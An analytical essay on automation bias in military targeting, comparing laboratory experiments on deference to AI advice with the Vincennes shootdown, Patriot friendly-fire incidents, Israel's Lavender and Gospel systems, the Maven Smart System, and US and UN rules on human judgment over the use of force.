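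To choose the morally difficult scenarios, the researchers asked five serving officers to sort 128 situations, and the officers judged 55 of them morally demanding. Another five officers then said whether they would attack in each of the 55, and the researchers kept 15 in which at least one officer would. According to the supplement to *Split-Second Decisions*, the officers chose to attack 20% of the time. If that figure refers to the 15 chosen scenarios, exactly one officer in five favoured attacking in each. The researchers take the figure as confirmation that the scenarios were difficult, but it looks more like substantial agreement, since four officers out of five chose restraint. The time-pressure experiment with 36 participants used the same three types of trial. If it also used these scenarios, its participants attacked three times as often as the officers would have.

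### Feeling less responsible

All four experiments on attack decisions found that participants felt less responsible when an AI assisted them. The drop ranged from about 25 points on the 200-point scale with the radar system's recommendations to about six points in the time-pressure experiment. In *Split-Second Decisions*, participants seemed to adjust their sense of responsibility when the AI was wrong, so they did not always treat its involvement as an excuse.

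These ratings may partly reflect what participants thought they ought to say, so the radar experiment also included an indirect measure. Cadets estimated the time between confirming their choice and hearing a tone, because people tend to perceive this interval as shorter when they feel they caused the outcome. The level of assistance had no detectable effect on these estimates, even though the responsibility cadets reported fell steeply. They may have felt just as much in control of the key press while believing that the system shared responsibility for the choice.

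That belief may be correct, since a system that recommends an attack does contribute to it. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, a study of public attitudes in the United States, Japan and Germany, people also partly excused humans higher in the chain of command who worked with an autonomous system instead of another human. An operator who feels less responsible, or expects others to excuse her, may check the advice less carefully. In the radar experiment, though, cadets made slightly better choices with the recommendations that most reduced their sense of responsibility. Those recommendations were always sound, so cadets who stopped checking them would not have made worse choices as a result.

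## What fielded weapons and targeting systems show

The experiments measured decisions in which a mistake could not kill anyone. Evidence about real decisions comes from the use of the Aegis combat system on US warships, the US Army's Patriot missile batteries, Israel's Lavender and Gospel software, and the US military's Maven Smart System. Official inquiries examined fatal mistakes by Aegis and Patriot crews. Most of the public evidence on the Israeli software and Maven comes from journalists, unnamed officers and the armed forces themselves.

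### The airliner and the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both Iran's air force and civilian airlines. The airliner was 27 minutes late, and its route took it towards the ship. Seven minutes after takeoff, two of the ship's missiles hit the airliner, killing about 290 people.

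The official inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), does not support the claim by Kahn and colleagues that the crew overrode a correct identification by Aegis. They give this as an example of algorithm aversion, and the earlier brief on automation bias by Kahn and colleagues makes the same claim. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the findings that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. That still required human judgment, and a sailor labelled this aircraft "unknown-assumed enemy" as it left the coast. Aegis did correctly record that the aircraft was climbing steadily and what code its transponder was sending.

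A transponder is a radio device that answers queries about an aircraft's identity. Military aircraft can answer in Mode II, while any aircraft can answer in Mode III. Flight 655 sent only Mode III, but one sailor's console briefly showed a Mode II code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and he announced a possible F-14. He had selected the airliner on his screen, but the area his console was querying did not move with it. He left that area near the airfield for almost 90 seconds, so the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

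The crew tried to check the aircraft's identity. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the officer coordinating air defence accepted the Mode II report because Iranian military aircraft could send both codes, so a Mode III signal did not rule out a fighter. He had a sailor look for the flight in the published schedule, but the sailor did not find it, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones. The crew also radioed repeated warnings and got no answer. The investigators thought the airliner's pilot, busy with his climb and air traffic control, was probably not listening to the distress frequency.

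In the last minute or so, crew members reported that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, as if to attack, but it was climbing through about 12,000 feet. The sailor who made most of these reports should have had the right altitude on his own console. The captain's main adviser on air threats had a readout in front of him but passed the reports on without looking at it. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said. The large screens that the captain relied on could not show altitude in real time.

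Two medical officers who studied the crew's testimony suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people who are sure of a story unconsciously distort new information to fit it. Several crew members remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. The investigators traced one of these memories to a moment 33 seconds after the missiles struck, when the airliner was falling into the sea.

Captain Will Rogers learned of a possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, and for much of that time he was directing the fight with the gunboats. The general who first reviewed the inquiry estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide. Rogers had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but he held off because it was not emitting the radar signals he expected from a fighter. The ship launched its missiles when the aircraft was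 about 10 miles away.

The investigators and reviewers disagreed about whether correct information would have saved the airliner. The investigating admiral thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the combat system's data, and the general thought that the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that any single item would have been decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered and was close enough to attack from its true altitude. All three were senior officers judging their own armed forces, but they relied on detailed recorded data that a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, corroborated.

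The Vincennes case is a poor example of algorithm aversion because nobody on the ship saw the label "airliner" and rejected it. Some of the crew misread or misremembered correct numbers, and their superiors trusted their reports. Rogers and his adviser accepted a confident recommendation without checking it, as participants in the drone task often did, but their advice came from colleagues and they had the means to check it.

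Rogers also heard at least one contrary opinion, from an officer who saw the aircraft slowly climbing and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Two crew members of the Sides recalled judging that it was a flight carrying pilgrims. Their captain considered it no threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship. He was in less danger than Rogers, so he had less reason to fear sparing an enemy.

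An Iraqi aircraft had struck the USS Stark in the Gulf the year before, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. Fear of attack may explain why the crew accepted the label "enemy" so readily, whereas participants in the drone task, who were in no danger, were more reluctant to accept "enemy" than "ally".

### Patriot batteries and friendly aircraft

Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reported that Patriot batteries shot down one British and one American fighter during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people. In both cases, the battery had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

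The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the fullest public account of the first shootdown. On the night of 22 March, a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a symbol on a Patriot crew's radar display identified it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) coming straight at them. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They queried the aircraft's transponder, got no reply and fired.

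The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry named several causes. The software's criteria for recognizing such missiles covered many types from around the world, when they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew probably could not see. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted transponder mode that all coalition aircraft used. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the airspace.

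US Central Command officials put more weight on the transponder. In *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), they attribute the misidentification to its failure and say that the crew followed existing procedures and the rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may fire. The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but listed the rules themselves among the causes.

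The crew's main check, querying the transponder, added little new evidence. The software already used the lack of a transponder reply as one of its reasons for classifying an object as a hostile missile. When the crew also got no reply, they probably took this as confirmation. A useful check would have needed a different source, such as a flight plan, another radar or a call to headquarters.

Waiting might also have helped, even if the crew had not used the time to think harder. The board concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But a crew facing a real anti-radiation missile could die by waiting, and the army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

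The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, judged Patriot's largely automatic procedures a poor match for the war. Its designers had chosen these procedures to prepare for heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days of fighting, the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

When real missiles are this rare, a large share of the alarms from even very accurate software will be false. Suppose the software wrongly marked one friendly sortie in 4,500 as a missile. It would be correct on 99.98% of friendly flights, but over 41,000 sorties it would raise about nine false alarms, as many as there were ballistic missiles. Half of the missile symbols would then be wrong. A crew trained on simulated attacks, where nearly every missile symbol is genuine, would have no reason to suspect this. The board's criticism of the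 broad criteria suggests that Iraq had few anti-radiation missiles. If so, the Tornado's crew faced even worse odds.

Trusting the system also had benefits. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine engagements with ballistic missiles as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. An order to distrust every missile symbol might have saved three airmen but led to more deaths elsewhere.

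Patriot can fire by itself when crews set it to automatic mode, while a person watches and can stop it. According to Kahn and colleagues, army guidance from 2002 made automatic mode the default, but in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in a semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified aircraft. They quote a researcher who concluded that a semi-automatic system with inadequately trained staff is in effect fully automated. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training. People had been in control throughout on the Vincennes, so more human involvement does not by itself prevent such mistakes.

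### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

The Israeli military has used at least two AI tools to find targets in Gaza. The Gospel reviews surveillance data and recommends targets, mainly buildings and other structures. A human analyst then decides whether to pass them on. According to journalists, Lavender lists people whom software has linked to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israeli military until early 2023, said that its targeting division produced 100 targets a day in the war of May 2021, and that the military attacked about half of them. He said that the military had previously produced 50 targets a year in Gaza. In November 2023 the military said that the division had identified more than 12,000 targets in the new war. It did not say how many of these began as recommendations from the Gospel, so the total does not measure how many strikes the software caused.

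The main allegations about Lavender come from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to the magazines +972 and Local Call in 2024. The Guardian, which received their testimony, reported that Lavender had at one point listed as many as 37,000 men. The officers said the military approved its broad use after a sample check found it 90% accurate. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day, adding nothing but a "stamp of approval". In earlier wars, according to the same reporting, officers had discussed each person before a legal adviser signed off.

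The Israeli military rejected this account, saying it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one, and that the "system" was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its directives required analysts to examine every target independently and confirm that it met the definitions in international law. Both accounts could be partly true, because the officers described practice while much of the military's reply described its rules. No public inquiry has had access to the records that would show how analysts worked.

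Kahn and colleagues side partly with the military. They write that early reports of people having only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. They cite one later press report for this and do not discuss it further. Even if they are right, the officers' complaint could still be valid, because a commander who accepts a list at a given confidence level may leave the reviewer with little to do.

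The evidence a reviewer examined matters more than how long the review took. A reviewer may need only twenty seconds to confirm a name after a long investigation by other analysts, but could spend an hour rereading the data behind a recommendation and still miss an error in them. The published accounts do not establish whether reviewers routinely consulted evidence that Lavender had not used, as the military's rule of independent examination would require.

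If the 90% figure applied to a list of 37,000 men, about 3,700 of them would not have been militants. Both numbers are uncertain. The published accounts do not describe how the military chose the sample or determined who was a militant. If the people who checked the sample relied on much the same intelligence as the software, the 90% figure measures how often they agreed with the software, not how often it was right.

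An officer who knew the error rate and accepted it was not overtrusting the software. One of the six officers defended accepting it, saying that in wartime it was not worth spending much time on a junior militant and that "you're willing to take the margin of error". By the rule in the first section, striking at 90% certainty makes sense only if a wrongful strike is no more than nine times as bad as sparing a militant. Sparing a junior militant does less harm than sparing a senior one, so striking him should require more certainty. The officers also said that the military often bombed such men at home, where a strike could kill their families even if the identification was right. If their account is accurate, the main fault was that commanders were willing to accept these risks, and making reviewers more sceptical of AI would not have corrected it.

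A report on the 2021 war by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a US think tank, found that the Gospel had data on what was a target but not on what wasn't, because analysts had discarded the intelligence they rejected. Software trained this way can repeat a mistake that people have already caught. The institute's vice president hoped the military had since fixed the problem.

More recent reporting suggests that software now filters information earlier, before people see it. In 2026 the newspaper Haaretz described internal Israeli documents about a system on board surveillance drones that detects and classifies targets and selects which information to pass on. Someone reviewing a strike can question a target that the software flags, but has no obvious way to notice a civilian the software did not report.

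### Maven and the war against Iran

The Maven Smart System combines data from many sensors and uses image recognition to help US military staff identify targets. Kahn and colleagues write that the army's 18th Airborne Corps used it with 20 people to match a targeting unit from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. They also say that it cut targeting time by a factor of 100. That figure may instead describe the saving in staff, since 2,000 divided by 20 is also 100.

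The same paper, dated May 2026, describes Maven's role in the war that the United States and Israel fought against Iran in 2026. US Central Command reportedly used it extensively to bring information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, which helped US forces attack thousands of targets in a short time. Kahn and her co-authors rely on press reporting, which shows that Maven was probably important to the pace of the campaign, but not how many targets the software proposed first, how often staff rejected them, or whether any wrongful strike resulted from a bad recommendation.

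Smaller staffs could mean less scrutiny of each target. If 20 people working 12 hours each had to prepare 1,000 targets in a day, they could spend about 14 minutes of one person's time on each, whereas 2,000 people could spend 24 hours. If the software only saves people from searching through files and copying coordinates, 14 minutes may be enough for the remaining judgment. But if the larger staff also caught errors by looking at each target from several sides, the smaller staff would mostly lose that check. Finding out which happened would require comparing the two staffs' mistakes as well as the number of targets they produce.

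Maven's users are under time pressure because they have many targets to assess and their commanders want to act before the enemy moves. Unlike Aegis and Patriot crews, the headquarters staff using Maven are not responding to an approaching missile, and they could often take longer over a building or a parked launcher. An armed force can reduce the pressure by adding staff or accepting fewer strikes, which the crew of a ship under attack cannot do.

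### Where the cases resemble the experiments

| | Source of the wrong answer | Time to decide | Possible independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merced drone task | A robot advising at random | No limit, after 5.2 seconds of viewing | A fading memory of a symbol |
| Vincennes | A stray transponder code and the crew's misreports | 3 minutes 40 seconds, during a gun battle | Altitude on nearby consoles |
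| Tornado shootdown | Software that classified an aircraft as a missile | About one minute | A wider air picture, which the battery lacked |
| Lavender, as officers alleged | Software that listed people as militants | About 20 seconds per name | Other intelligence, if the reviewer consulted it |

The Patriot crew's position most resembled that of the Merced participants. Both groups had little time and hardly any way to check the advice, and the people in charge had presented the system as competent. But the crew saw the system's label before they could form an opinion, while the participants in the drone task gave their own answers first. The Vincennes case is more like the easier rounds of the aircraft task, in which the evidence needed to correct a mistake was on display and some people didn't use it.

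Feedback also came too late to help in the real cases. The crew of the Vincennes reported 25 minutes after the shootdown that they had destroyed an F-14. The ship's regional command later learned that Flight 655 was overdue in Dubai, but more than nine hours after the shootdown a report from the ship still described an F-14 descending through 7,800 feet. The truth emerged because an airliner full of passengers had failed to arrive. After a strike on a house in a war zone, there may be no similar evidence that the software misidentified the people inside.

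Real crews work in teams, which gives them more chances to catch a mistake only if the members check separately. If four people each have a one-in-ten chance of misreading a number and they read it independently, all four will misread it once in 10,000 times. If three of them repeat what the first one says, all four will be wrong one time in ten. Three other members of the Vincennes crew supported the report that the airliner was descending, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached that conclusion independently.

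Crews also draw on several other sources, such as transponders, flight schedules, radar emissions and radio warnings. In both shootdowns for which detailed accounts exist, they treated the absence of a reply as a sign of hostility. Silence is weaker evidence of hostility when friendly or civilian aircraft often fail to reply too. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 20% chance that an aircraft is hostile, and that nine out of ten hostile pilots would ignore a warning. If one airliner crew in 20 would also fail to answer, silence raises the chance that the aircraft is hostile to 82%. If half of them would fail to answer, the chance rises to 31%. The Vincennes crew had little information about how often airliners in the Gulf missed such warnings.

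The drone task had nothing equivalent to rules of engagement or training, and each participant decided for herself what justified a strike. Rules and training can prevent careless decisions, but they can also make a mistake part of the procedure. Kahn and colleagues contrast the army, which trained Patriot crews to favour the system's decisions, with the navy, which trained Aegis crews to favour their own. Both approaches succeeded for long periods, and both led to disasters. The people who fired were often following their training, so the experiments cover only part of the problem by focusing on one person's willingness to defer to a robot.

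### Why accidents cannot give a rate of over-reliance

These disasters do not provide a figure comparable to the rate at which the Merced participants deferred to the robot. To calculate one, a researcher would need to know how often a system was wrong and how often its users followed it when it was. Inquiries count only the cases in which users followed a wrong system and somebody died.

In 2003, Patriot crews fired on two friendly aircraft. If they saw ten friendly aircraft wrongly marked as missiles, they followed the wrong classification 20% of the time, but if they saw 1,000, they followed it 0.2% of the time. The Defense Science Board estimated that the batteries may have had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft. Its public summary does not say how many of these produced a false alarm, and when a crew correctly held fire, there was no accident to investigate.

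Choosing cases by their outcome also makes deference to a system's advice look worse than it is. Investigators closely examine cases in which an operator followed wrong advice and killed a friendly pilot, but when an operator follows correct advice and destroys a real missile, the event is recorded as a success for the weapon and nobody asks whether she checked the advice. Even a crew that trusted an imperfect system exactly as much as it should would occasionally cause an accident, and investigators who studied only that accident could not tell this crew from one that trusted the system blindly.

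Even a thorough inquiry may be unable to establish what an operator thought before the machine or a colleague influenced her, whereas experimenters can compare a participant's first answer with the last. The Vincennes investigators could reconstruct which buttons many of the crew had pressed, but not the console actions of the three people who mattered most: the captain, his air-defence adviser and his tactical officer. The Defense Science Board noted that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the Patriot incidents.

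Accident records do show how mistakes happen in real equipment, such as a query area that stays behind when the aircraft moves or a transponder that fails without warning its crew. To calculate a rate, an armed force could log every recommendation, the operator's response and, where possible, whether the recommendation was correct. Maven and similar systems could presumably record the recommendations and responses automatically.

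### What the rules ask of the human

The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. The version issued in January 2023 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot, and it does not define the appropriate level, which may vary with the weapon and the situation. It also calls for realistic testing, training that covers a system's limitations, and displays that trained operators can easily understand. Displays were a problem on the Vincennes, and Crowe recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

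The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It may not apply directly to software like Maven, because that software prepares information for people who then order a strike with a separate weapon. A bad recommendation can still lead to just as many deaths.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers military AI more broadly. It is not legally binding, and nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. Under its training provision, which Kahn and colleagues quote, people who use or approve the use of these systems should understand them well enough to make judgments suited to the context and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias".

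Governments have also discussed the issue in a United Nations group of experts on lethal autonomous weapons. The group's provisional text of May 2025 would have states take measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The wording was still under negotiation, with the group due to report in 2026, so later drafts may differ. Training alone would not satisfy this provision, because a state cannot detect automation bias without observing how its operators respond to wrong advice. Because the group's subject is autonomous weapons, states may dispute whether the text should also cover software that only advises.

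Requiring human approval does not solve the problem the experiments found. All the Merced participants had the final say, were told that the robot could be wrong, and still deferred to it in most disagreements. The Patriot crew already had the authority to hold fire, and a rule requiring their approval would not have given them the missing codes or a link to headquarters. Someone who approves a recommendation without any independent evidence is unlikely to improve the decision.

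Approval can still be valuable because it makes a particular person answerable for the strike and lets her stop it for reasons other than the target's identity, such as children entering the building. Rogers used his authority to delay firing at the airliner when one piece of evidence did not fit, although he then ran out of time. These are good reasons to require approval, but they do not show that the person approving will notice when the machine is wrong.

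The Israeli military's stated rule that analysts must examine each target independently addresses the weakness more directly than simply requiring approval. The rule is useful only if analysts have the time and separate information to follow it, which the officers' allegations call into question. To check compliance, outsiders would need to know how often analysts rejected recommendations and how many of the wrong ones they caught, because a signature on each order shows only that someone approved it. The directive, the declaration and the UN wording on automation bias set no standard for either figure.
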